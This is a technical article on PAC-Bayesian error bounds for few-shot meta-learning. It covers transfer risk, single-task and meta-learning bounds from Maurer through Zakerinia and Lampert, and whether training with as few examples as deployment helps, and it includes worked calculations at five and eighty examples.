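# PAC-Bayesian bounds for few-shot transfer, and whether training with as few examples as deployment reduces error

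## Few-shot learning and PAC-Bayesian bounds: the background

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with tasks for which only a handful of labelled examples exist. A few-shot system does most of its learning beforehand, on many similar tasks, and then adapts to a new task from its few examples. PAC-Bayesian theory, a part of statistical learning theory, provides upper limits on how often such a system will err on data it has not seen (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The theory bears on how developers train these systems. The earlier tasks often have hundreds of examples each and the new ones perhaps five, so a developer can train the system on five examples at a time, as in deployment, or on all the available examples.

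### A five-way one-shot task

Suppose a program gets five labelled photographs, one each of a fox, a kettle, a canoe, a violin and a mushroom, and must sort further photographs into these five classes, none of which appeared in its training. Researchers call this a 5-way 1-shot task because there are five classes and one labelled example (one shot) per class. The program adapts using the five labelled photographs, called the support set. The developer then scores it on the further photographs, say ten of each class, called the query set. With $N$ classes and $k$ shots per class, the program adapts on $m = Nk$ examples, which is five here, and random guessing is right one time in $N$ on average.

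Much of this set-up goes back to Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They assembled miniImageNet, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, and used 80 classes for training and the other 20 for testing. Comparing raw pixels classified 23.0% of 5-way 1-shot queries correctly, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Their best model reached 46.6%, and 60.0% with five shots.

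That system, the matching network, uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It compares the embedding of a query with the embedding of each support example, converts the similarities into weights that add up to one, and predicts the label with the largest total weight. For a new task, only the support set changes, while the network's parameters stay the same.

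To train the network, Vinyals and colleagues simulate such tasks. They draw a few of the training classes, a few examples of each as a support set, and another batch of examples from the same classes. The network predicts the batch's labels from the support set, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Each round is called an episode, and the next episode uses other classes. Learning across many tasks to do better on new ones is called meta-training. In miniImageNet, the developer has 600 photographs of each training class, but an episode can use one, five or fifty of them per class for adaptation. Below, $m_i$ is the number of examples held for training task $i$, $m_i'$ is the number used for adaptation when training on that task, and $m$ is the number that will be available in a deployment task.

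### From a task to the transfer risk

Practice on old tasks helps with new ones only if the two have something in common. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) provides the usual way to state this. A single learning task is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels, and an environment is a distribution over such tasks. In a face-recognition environment, for instance, the likely tasks all have the form "is this Mary or someone else?", with a different person each time. Baxter proved that if a learner finds a good set of candidate solutions for enough tasks from an environment, the same set will probably be good for new tasks from that environment.

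Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning*, also include the sample size in the definition of an environment. Their environment $T$ produces pairs $(D, m)$, where $D$ is the data distribution of a task and $m$ is the number of examples the learner will get from it. Two environments can therefore contain the same kinds of problem and still differ in how many examples they provide.

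The learner carries a prior $P$ from task to task. This is a distribution over possible predictors that gives more weight to those which earlier tasks have made plausible. A base learner takes this prior and the new task's sample $S$ and returns an adapted distribution $Q(S,P)$. It might run a few steps of gradient descent from a learned starting point, or make comparisons like those in a matching network. The adaptation error $L(Q(S,P),D)$ is the average error of the adapted distribution on fresh data from the same task. It can be large even when the adapted predictor gets every support example right, which is easy with five examples.

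Averaging the adaptation error over everything that chance decides gives the quantity that Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, named the transfer risk. In the notation of Ding and colleagues it is

$$R(\mathcal{Q},T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(Q(S,P),D)\,\big]\qquad\text{with } (D,m)\sim T,\ \text{then } S\sim D^m,\ \text{and } P\sim\mathcal{Q}.$$

The average is over the tasks that the environment might produce and the samples of size $m$ that each task might supply. It is also over priors, because the theory lets meta-training end with a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ over priors (a hyper-posterior) instead of a single one. If meta-training ends with one prior, the average is only over tasks and samples. The $m$ in the formula is the deployment sample size, so a developer who tests the base learner with 600 examples per class is measuring the transfer risk of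 a different environment.

### How a PAC-Bayesian bound works

We can't compute the transfer risk or the error on a single task directly, because the underlying distributions are unknown. The single-task case already contains the main idea. Suppose a predictor is fixed in advance and its loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ random examples, the predictor's true error exceeds its error on those examples by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. The confidence level is $1-\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the bound fails for at most one sample in twenty.

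The guarantee no longer holds if the learner looks at the data before choosing its predictor, because it may then choose one that fits by luck. If it chooses among $M$ candidates, $\ln(M/\delta)$ has to replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound, and the added $\ln M$ accounts for the choice. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best observed error of 26%, where the formula limits the error to 32.2% at 95% confidence. Alquier then applies the same formula to a small neural network with about a million two-valued weights and 10,000 training images, and gets a limit several times larger than 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

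A prior lets the bound penalise some predictors more than others. Before seeing the data, the learner spreads a total weight of one over the candidates. Choosing predictor $h$ then adds a penalty of $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is smaller for predictors with more weight. PAC-Bayesian theory extends this by letting the learner choose a distribution $Q$ over predictors, called the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ need not follow from Bayes' rule. The guarantee also does not depend on the prior being true in any sense (McAllester, 2003, *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*), so a poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

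To predict with a posterior $Q$, the program draws a predictor at random from $Q$ for each input and uses its answer. The classical bounds limit the average error of this procedure, called the Gibbs error. Practitioners mostly run one fixed predictor instead, so the bounds don't directly cover its error. For the linear classifiers that Pentina and Lampert study, the fixed predictor's error is at most twice the Gibbs error.

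Moving from $P$ to $Q$ has a price, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each predictor, take the logarithm of its weight under $Q$ and subtract the logarithm of its weight under $P$. The divergence is the average of this difference when $Q$ supplies the predictors:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\ln Q(h)-\ln P(h)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$, and it equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ when $Q$ puts all its weight on a single predictor $h$. A divergence of 5 corresponds to picking one out of roughly 150 equally weighted candidates. When both distributions are bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, centered on two settings of a network's weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the settings divided by $2\sigma^2$. It then depends only on how far adaptation moves the weights from the prior's center, in units of $\sigma$.

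With these pieces in place, the bound of McAllester is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$L(Q,D)\le \hat L(Q,S)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln m+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $\hat L(Q,S)$ is the Gibbs error on the sample itself. Since the inequality covers all posteriors at once, the learner may pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest.

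A sharper version is due to Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a result that other authors date to 2004:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q,S)\,\big\|\,L(Q,D)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The small kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two error rates, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. One uses the bound by setting $q$ to the observed error and finding the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality.

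### The change of measure

The proof is short, and its key step is a change of measure from the prior to the posterior. Let $f(h)=m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h,S)\|L(h,D))$, which is large when predictor $h$'s loss on the sample is far from its expected loss. Maurer shows that for any predictor fixed in advance, the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt m$. The prior $P$ does not depend on the sample, so the same bound holds when $h$ is drawn at random from $P$. By Markov's inequality, the average of $e^{f(h)}$ under the prior then exceeds $2\sqrt m/\delta$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

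All of that concerns the prior, however, and the learner uses $Q$. The link is an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for every $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}f(h)\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}e^{f(h)}.$$

Reweighting the prior $P$ by $e^{f}$ and normalizing gives a distribution $P_f$. The right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_f)$, which is never negative, so the inequality holds. Substituting the bound from the previous step shows that the average of $f$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$. Because the kl function is convex, averaging the error rates before applying it cannot increase the left-hand side, and dividing by $m$ then gives Maurer's bound. The proof works however the learner chose $Q$, but it requires $P$ to be fixed before the sample is drawn. A few-shot learner meets that condition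 by taking its prior from other tasks.

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge 2(q-p)^2$, turns the result into a plain limit on the gap between true and observed error:

$$L(Q,D)-\hat L(Q,S)\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The 2 in this denominator belongs only in the square-root form. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) also has $2m$ in Maurer's kl bound, which would make the bound twice as strong. Maurer's original has $m$ (he writes $n$ for the sample size), as does the restatement in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021).

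A small calculation confirms that $2m$ cannot be right. Take a fixed predictor with a true error of 40%, so that the divergence is zero. It gets five random examples right with probability $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. Whenever that happens, the version with $2m$ gives an upper bound of at most 36% on the error at 95% confidence. The bound therefore fails at least 7.8% of the time, more than the 5% it allows. The mistake doesn't affect the new results of Zakerinia and Lampert, whose own theorem has the correct $m$ when reduced to a single task.

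### Five examples against eighty

At few-shot sample sizes, details that theorists usually ignore determine whether a bound is vacuous. Alquier reproduces an older version of McAllester's theorem that has larger constants. With $m=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of zero, that version allows a gap of 1.29, which is vacuous, while the 2003 version allows 0.86 and the square-root form of Maurer's bound allows 0.67. Maurer proved the bound only for eight or more examples, but Foong and colleagues point out that a direct numerical check covers one to seven, so it can be used at five.

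The table compares five examples with eighty, or one and sixteen per class in a 5-way task. The upper rows give the largest gap between true and observed error that the square-root form allows. The lower rows use the kl form directly, for a learner that makes no errors on its sample.

| 95% confidence | $m=5$ | $m=80$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, KL = 0 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Gap, KL = 5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Limit on the error, no sample errors, KL = 0 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
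| Limit on the error, no sample errors, KL = 5 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

With eighty examples, the prior matters a great deal. The gap stays below one half as long as the divergence stays below about 34, and a neural network that starts from an uninformed prior can easily have a divergence many times larger. A prior learned from related tasks places its weight near the eventual solutions, so the posterior can stay close to it. Pentina and Lampert describe the desired prior similarly, as one that lets the learner find a posterior that is close to the prior and also does well on the training set.

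With five examples the prior still matters, but no prior is good enough. Even at a divergence of zero the gap exceeds one half, and a divergence of zero is out of reach for a learner that has to adapt. It would mean that the posterior equals the prior and that the support set taught the learner nothing. In a 5-way task the numbering of the classes is arbitrary, so a predictor that ignores the support set can only guess. Imagine the best prior possible, one that spreads its weight evenly over 120 predictors which all separate the five classes without error and differ only in which class they call number one, number two and so on. Once the support set has settled the numbering, the learner has picked one predictor out of 120, at a price of $\ln 120$, or about 4.8. No prior can make full adaptation cheaper than this on average. The kl bound then limits the error to 84%, when guessing errs 80%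 of the time. (The match with a real episode is loose, since the theorem assumes independent draws and an episode takes exactly one example per class.)

Like PAC-Bayesian bounds, test-set bounds are weak when there are so few examples. Suppose the developer tests the adapted predictor on five fresh examples not used in adaptation, and it gets all of them right. Foong and colleagues give the binomial tail bound for this case, which is tight among bounds that rest on a test set alone. At 95% confidence, it certifies an error of no more than 45%, because a predictor that errs 45% of the time still gets five examples in a row right about once in twenty tries. Five examples carry too little information about one task to certify much, however the predictor was learned.

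The transfer risk is an average over tasks, though, so many tasks can give an accurate estimate of it even when each contributes little. Pentina and Lampert use this to learn the prior itself. In their bound, the uncertainty about the environment vanishes as the number of tasks grows, but the uncertainty within each task remains. A low transfer risk therefore means good average performance on future tasks, but gives little information about whether the fox-and-kettle program in front of the user is one of the successes.

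### Three things that "matching" can mean

Vinyals and colleagues justified their episodes with the principle that "test and train conditions must match," which later writers have often repeated. The phrase covers three separate practices, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

From here on, "matched training" means that the base learner adapts on as many examples per task during training as it will at deployment. If each deployment task will supply five labelled examples, the base learner also adapts on five during training, so that $m_i'=m$, even if the developer has more.

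It can also concern how the developer scores an episode. In deployment a predictor has to label examples it did not adapt on, and training can imitate that by scoring on a separate query set. This choice is independent of the number of examples. A learner may adapt on a hundred examples and be scored on a separate query set of another hundred. Or it may adapt on five and be scored on all the task's examples, including those five, as in the setting Ding and colleagues analyse. They add that their theorem also holds if the adaptation and query sets do not overlap. MAML, a popular method that learns a starting point for gradient descent, usually keeps them separate.

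Finally, deployment tasks may differ in kind from training tasks. Vinyals and colleagues warned that their model will stop working when the two are far apart. In one comparison, they trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 118 classes held back, and used its embeddings for 5-way 1-shot tasks on those classes. It got 87.6% right when the held-back classes were chosen at random, but 59.8% when they were all the classes of dogs. Some of that drop must come from dogs being hard to tell apart, but the results for raw pixels can't show how much, because they were about equally bad on both sets. Matching the number of shots in training to deployment does not make up for the missing dog classes. Most of the theory assumes that this problem does not arise. For example, *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler,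 2019) assumes that every unseen class comes from the same distribution as the training classes.

### The matching argument and its rivals

Ding and colleagues argue for matching the number of examples in training and deployment because a base learner that adapts on many examples is stronger than the one that will be deployed. Its training error therefore underestimates the transfer risk. If the base learner adapts on as few examples as deployment will offer, the estimate is for the learner that will be deployed, and the bound needs no extra penalty for the difference. The remaining examples of each training task are still useful because they help measure the error more precisely.

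Cao and colleagues give an intuitive explanation. When support data are scarce, the main danger is overfitting, so meta-training should give the base learner a strong prior. When support data are plentiful, a weaker prior lets the learner fit the task better. A prior tuned for scarce data may therefore be wrong for plentiful data, and vice versa.

One alternative is full-data training, in which the base learner adapts to each task using all the examples the developer has for it. A predictor fitted to hundreds of examples is a far better guide to a task's solution than one fitted to five, so a prior built from such predictors may work well for a five-example learner even if training never used sets of five. Reptile trains this way, moving a shared starting point towards the solutions of the training tasks, and Ding and colleagues derive it from a separate bound.

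The other rival view is that there may be no single number to match. Cao and colleagues note that researchers usually use the same number of shots in training and testing, but in real use nobody can expect to know in advance how many labelled examples an unseen task will have. On this view, the developer should want one system that works with a range of example counts, and matching at exactly five is a convenience for benchmarking.

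## Bounds when training and deployment tasks are drawn alike

The standard theory of meta-learning keeps Baxter's assumption that the $n$ training tasks $(D_i,m_i)$ and all future tasks are independent draws from one environment $T$. This assumption makes training match deployment. A new task has about as many examples as a typical training task, and the base learner adapts to each training task using all $m_i$ of its examples. The open question is how well a limited number of tasks, each with a limited sample, can represent the environment.

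### Distributions over priors

If a developer tries many priors on the training tasks and keeps the best one, that prior may have scored well by luck. A learner who tries many predictors on one sample has the same problem. Pentina and Lampert solve it by applying the PAC-Bayesian construction to priors as well as predictors. Before seeing any task, the developer chooses a hyper-prior $\mathcal P$, a distribution over priors. After seeing the training tasks, the developer chooses a hyper-posterior $\mathcal Q$, and the error bound grows with its divergence from $\mathcal P$. If each prior is a bell curve over a network's weights, the hyper-prior can be a wide bell curve over possible centers, and the hyper-posterior a narrow one around the center that suits the training tasks. For a new task, the learner draws a prior from $\mathcal Q$ and adapts it to the new sample.

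The developer can observe the average error of the adapted predictors on the samples they adapted to,

$$\hat R(\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat L\big(Q_i,S_i\big),\qquad Q_i=Q(S_i,P).$$

This number can mislead in two ways. The adapted predictors may do worse on fresh data from the same tasks, and the learned prior may suit the training tasks better than future ones. Pentina and Lampert deal with the two dangers separately. They place a third quantity between $\hat R(\mathcal Q)$ and the transfer risk, namely the average true error on the training tasks,

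$$\tilde R(\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(Q_i,D_i\big).$$

### The bound in two steps

Both steps use the same lemma. Let $X_1,\dots,X_l$ be independent observations, and let $f$ stand for whatever the learner chooses. Observation $k$ adds a term $g_k(f,X_k)$ to a total, and this term varies by at most $c_k$. Fix a reference distribution $G_0$ over $f$ and a number $\lambda>0$ in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $G$ over $f$ then satisfies

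$$\mathbb E_{f\sim G}\sum_k\big(\mathbb E\,g_k-g_k(f,X_k)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(G\|G_0)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda8\sum_k c_k^2 .$$

The proof is the same change of measure as for a single task, with Hoeffding's lemma limiting the average of the exponential.

Within the tasks, each observation is one labelled example. The learner's choice $f$ is a prior together with one predictor per task, $(P,h_1,\dots,h_n)$. Under the reference distribution, $P$ comes from the hyper-prior and every $h_i$ comes from $P$, so the reference doesn't depend on the data. An example of task $i$ contributes its loss divided by $nm_i$. The squared ranges therefore add up to $\sum_i m_i/(nm_i)^2=1/(n\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. Setting $\lambda=n\sqrt{\bar m}$ and allowing a failure probability of $\delta/2$ gives

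$$\tilde R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac1{8\sqrt{\bar m}} .$$

The divergence splits this way because the logarithm of a product is a sum. One term measures the divergence of the hyper-posterior from the hyper-prior, and each task adds a term for the divergence of its posterior from the prior.

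To get from the training tasks to the environment, treat a whole task with its sample as one observation. The learner's choice is now only the prior $P$. Task $i$ contributes the true error that remains after adapting $P$ on its $m_i$ examples, divided by $n$. With $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and the other half of the failure probability,

$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\tilde R(\mathcal Q)+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac2\delta+\frac18\Big).$$

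Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem of Pentina and Lampert:

$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\text{const}.$$

The constant contains the terms with $\delta$ and $\frac18$, and it goes to zero as both $n$ and $\bar m$ grow. The developer can compute everything in the inequality except the transfer risk, and the inequality holds for all hyper-posteriors at once. A meta-learning method can therefore search for the $\mathcal Q$ that minimizes the right-hand side.

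### What more tasks buy, and what more examples buy

All tasks share a single penalty for the divergence between hyper-posterior and hyper-prior, so its weight in the bound falls as the number of tasks grows. With 10,000 tasks the weight is about 0.01, so a divergence of 10 adds about 0.1 to the bound. With unlimited tasks the penalty vanishes, and the developer can fit the prior to the environment as closely as the tasks allow.

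The average divergence between the task posteriors and the prior has a weight of $1/\sqrt{\bar m}$, which does not depend on $n$. Each new task adds its own divergence to the sum, so dividing by $n$ only gives an average. Only more examples per task reduce this weight. Conversely, if the number of tasks stays fixed while the number of examples per task grows without limit, the within-task terms vanish and the environment term remains. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, explain this asymmetry by noting that another example from a known task gives no new information about which other tasks will turn up, and another task does not reduce the uncertainty within the tasks already seen.

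The count $n$ also refers to independent tasks, which are scarcer than episodes. The 80 training classes of miniImageNet can form about 24 million different sets of five, but only 16 five-way tasks that share no classes. Running more episodes on the same photographs helps the optimization but does not tighten the theorem's bound.

### How task similarity enters

Task similarity affects the bound through the average divergence, since one prior can be close to many posteriors only if the posteriors are close to each other. The bound has no explicit measure of similarity.

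Pentina and Lampert work this out for linear predictors. The posterior for task $i$ is a Gaussian with unit variance centered at the task's weight vector $w_i$, and the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance centered at $w_P$. The base learner fits the sample while penalizing the squared distance from $w_P$, and the divergence of its posterior from the prior is $\|w_i-w_P\|^2/2$. Averaged over the tasks, this is half the mean squared distance between the solutions and the prior's center. The term is small if the solutions cluster around a common point, because meta-training can place the center there, but no center makes it small if they are widely scattered.

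Tasks can also be similar in some respects and different in others, and a prior with a separate width for each weight can represent this. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, trained such priors on variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one environment, every task shuffled the labels. The learned prior had narrow distributions for the lower layers of the network, which extract image features, and wide ones for the output layer, which has to learn the new labelling. In another environment, every task swapped some pixels, and the pattern reversed. The divergence divides each weight's squared movement by the prior's variance for that weight, so moving a weight adds little to the divergence where the tasks differ.

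Identifying these weights takes several tasks. With shuffled labels, a prior that Amit and Meir learned from one or two tasks did worse on new tasks than training from scratch, which had an error of 2.27%. A prior learned from three or more tasks did better. With swapped pixels, they needed more tasks before the prior helped as the number of swaps rose.

Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level*, give a case where one can count the gain. Suppose there are $M$ candidate predictors, but only $M^*$ of them are ever the best one for a task in the environment. They bound the excess risk, which is the transfer risk minus the error of an oracle that knows the best predictor for every task, by

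$$\frac{4\ln M^*}{\alpha m}+\frac{4M^*\ln(2eM/M^*)}{\beta n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the loss. A learner that treats each task in isolation has $\ln M$ in place of $\ln M^*$ and no second term. With a million candidates, of which 120 are ever the best, the logarithm drops from 13.8 to 4.8. The price is the second term, about $5{,}100/(\beta n)$ with $\beta$ below one, so it takes many thousands of tasks to make the exchange worthwhile. If a single predictor is best for every task, the within-task term disappears altogether. A five-way task can't get there, because of its 120 possible class numberings.

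### Tighter and more general bounds

The main weakness of the theorem of Pentina and Lampert is the form of its penalty. It charges $\mathrm{KL}/\sqrt m$, where the single-task bounds of McAllester and Maurer charge roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2m)}$. For a network with a divergence of 1,000 and 60,000 examples, the first is 4.1 and the second is 0.09. Amit and Meir obtain the better form by applying McAllester's bound to each task separately and then requiring all $n$ bounds to hold together:

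$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\ln\frac{2nm_i}\delta}{2(m_i-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac{2n}\delta}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The difference matters when the bound serves as a training objective. In the shuffled-label environment, networks trained to minimize this bound misclassified 0.9% of the images in new tasks. Networks trained to minimize Pentina and Lampert's bound misclassified 82.8%, because the penalties in that objective were much larger than the training error.

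However, separate bounds also have a drawback. The divergence of the hyper-posterior now appears under every task's square root, where it is divided by $m_i$ instead of $nm_i$, so adding tasks no longer makes it negligible. The term $\ln(2nm_i/\delta)$ also grows slowly with $n$. With five examples per task, an average divergence of $\ln 120$ and 10,000 tasks, the middle term is at least 1.5.

Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, return to a joint bound and leave its weights adjustable:

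$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+C.$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the bound of Riou and colleagues.) For losses between 0 and 1, the constant $C$ contains $\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\beta}{8m}$. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and $\beta=\sqrt m$ gives penalties like those of Pentina and Lampert, and the gap between the bound and the training error closes as tasks and examples accumulate. Choosing $\lambda=n$ and $\beta=m$ gives the divergences much less weight, but the bound then always exceeds the training error by at least 0.25. Rothfuss and colleagues note that the second choice can still be better for small samples. They also extend the theorem to unbounded losses, which are needed for regression.

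Their main advance is in how to find the hyper-posterior. Earlier methods had to solve an optimization problem for each task inside the optimization over priors. Rothfuss and colleagues use a base learner that reweights the prior by how well each predictor fits the sample, $Q_i(h)\propto P(h)\,e^{-\beta\hat L(h,S_i)}$. This is the Gibbs posterior, which minimizes the bound for its task. Its training error and its divergence then combine into a single number, $-\frac1\beta\ln Z_i(P)$, where $Z_i(P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,e^{-\beta\hat L(h,S_i)}$ is large if predictors from the prior already fit the sample. The task posteriors drop out of the bound, and the best hyper-posterior has a closed form:

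$$\mathcal Q^*(P)\propto\mathcal P(P)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda}{n\beta+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\ln Z_i(P)\Big).$$

A prior gets a large weight if it was plausible beforehand and predictors drawn from it do well on many training tasks. The formula is exact up to a normalizing constant, and in practice one approximates $\mathcal Q^*$ with standard methods.

A second line of work concerns how quickly the penalties shrink. In the fast-rate bounds of Guan and Lu (2022), they shrink as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Riou and colleagues point out that these bounds compare the true error with a multiple of the training error, and that bringing the multiple down to one restores the slow rate. The multiple has little effect when the training error is close to zero, but it matters when the base learner can't fit its samples. Riou and colleagues prove a different kind of fast rate, for the excess risk, in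 which the penalty for learning the prior shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, even if the individual tasks are too noisy for fast learning. Their proof needs exact Gibbs posteriors, and they leave open whether it extends to the approximations that neural networks require. Their bound also contains an oracle, so it describes how learning improves with more data but does not give a developer a number to check.

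These results all bound the average error over future tasks. Friedman and Meir (2023), in *Adaptive Meta-Learning via Data-Dependent PAC-Bayes Bounds*, instead bound the error on one particular new task. They use the hyper-posterior from meta-training as the hyper-prior for the new task and adjust it using the new sample. Their bound depends on how well the learned priors fit the new sample and does not include the number of training tasks. Their general theorem holds for a given hyper-posterior but not for all hyper-posteriors at once, so a learner cannot simply choose the one that minimizes the bound. A version for Gibbs posteriors does hold for all hyper-posteriors at once.

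With five examples, though, the version for Gibbs posteriors can guarantee very little. At $\beta=\sqrt m$ and 95% confidence, the error bound is 87% even if the adapted predictors make no errors on the sample and the hyper-posterior needs no adjustment. Guessing would be wrong 80% of the time on the same task. A data-dependent prior removes the explicit penalty for adaptation, but the guarantee for one task still depends on that task's five examples.

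Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert widen the theory in another direction. Many few-shot systems do not learn a prior over predictors at all. A matching network, for example, learns an embedding, and other methods learn an optimizer or a second network that produces the weights of the first. Zakerinia and colleagues therefore let meta-training choose a distribution $\rho$ over learning algorithms $A$, starting from a fixed distribution $\pi$. If all algorithms share one hyper-prior and each task has $m$ examples, the transfer risk exceeds the training error by at most

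$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt n}\delta}{2n}}+\mathbb E_{A\sim\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q(A)\|\mathcal P)+\sum_i\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q(A)}\mathrm{KL}(A(S_i)\|P)+\ln\frac{8mn}\delta+1}{2mn}} .$$

The hyper-posterior $\mathcal Q(A)$ now only measures how similar the outputs of algorithm $A$ are across tasks, and the learner need not use it on a new task. Separating the algorithm from the prior can also improve results. In a shuffled-label experiment, Zakerinia and colleagues learned the network's starting point and the center of its penalty separately, whereas earlier methods used one prior for both. Their error on new tasks was 7.9%, compared with 13.7% for Amit and Meir's method. In the pixel environment, both methods had an error of 9.9%.

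This bound keeps the square-root form of Amit and Meir but pools the tasks under a single root, so the confidence term is spread over all $mn$ examples. Zakerinia and colleagues compared it with five earlier bounds on a test problem from Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues (2022), *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior*. The tasks are two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs and five examples each. They are very similar, since their weight vectors scatter around the point (10, 10) with a standard deviation of 3. The new bound dropped below 100% with ten training tasks, while the others were vacuous with fewer than twenty.

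A five-way task is harder because even the best possible prior leaves an average divergence of $\ln 120$. The table shows the limit that some of the bounds place on the transfer risk in that case, given an unlimited number of tasks and adapted predictors that make no errors on their samples.

| Bound | $m=5$ | $m=80$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, with $\lambda=n$ and $\beta=m$ | 1.21 | 0.31 |
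| Zakerinia and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| kl form for equal sample sizes, in Zakerinia and Lampert | 0.62 | 0.06 |

Better proofs reduce the bound at five examples from 220% to 62%. The kl bound for a single task gives 84% under the same conditions, and the 22-point difference comes entirely from pooling the confidence term over many tasks. The remaining 62% comes from the divergence itself, $1-e^{-(\ln 120)/5}$, and adding more tasks does not reduce it.

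### Tasks with different numbers of examples

Fast-rate bounds of the kl type used to require that all tasks have the same number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert show why the usual proof fails when the numbers differ. The proof applies the kl function to the average error over all tasks and needs an upper bound on the mean of $e^{n\lambda\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu\|\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the true error rate, $\hat\mu$ is the observed average and $\lambda$ acts as the sample size in the resulting bound.

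A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose $\mu$ is tiny and a single error occurs in the smallest task, which has $m_{\min}$ examples. That error raises $\hat\mu$ to $1/(nm_{\min})$, which makes the exponential of order $\mu^{-\lambda/m_{\min}}$. The probability of such an error is proportional to $\mu$. The product of this probability and the exponential grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero unless $\lambda\le m_{\min}$, so the old proof can only give a bound that treats every task as if it had the smallest sample.

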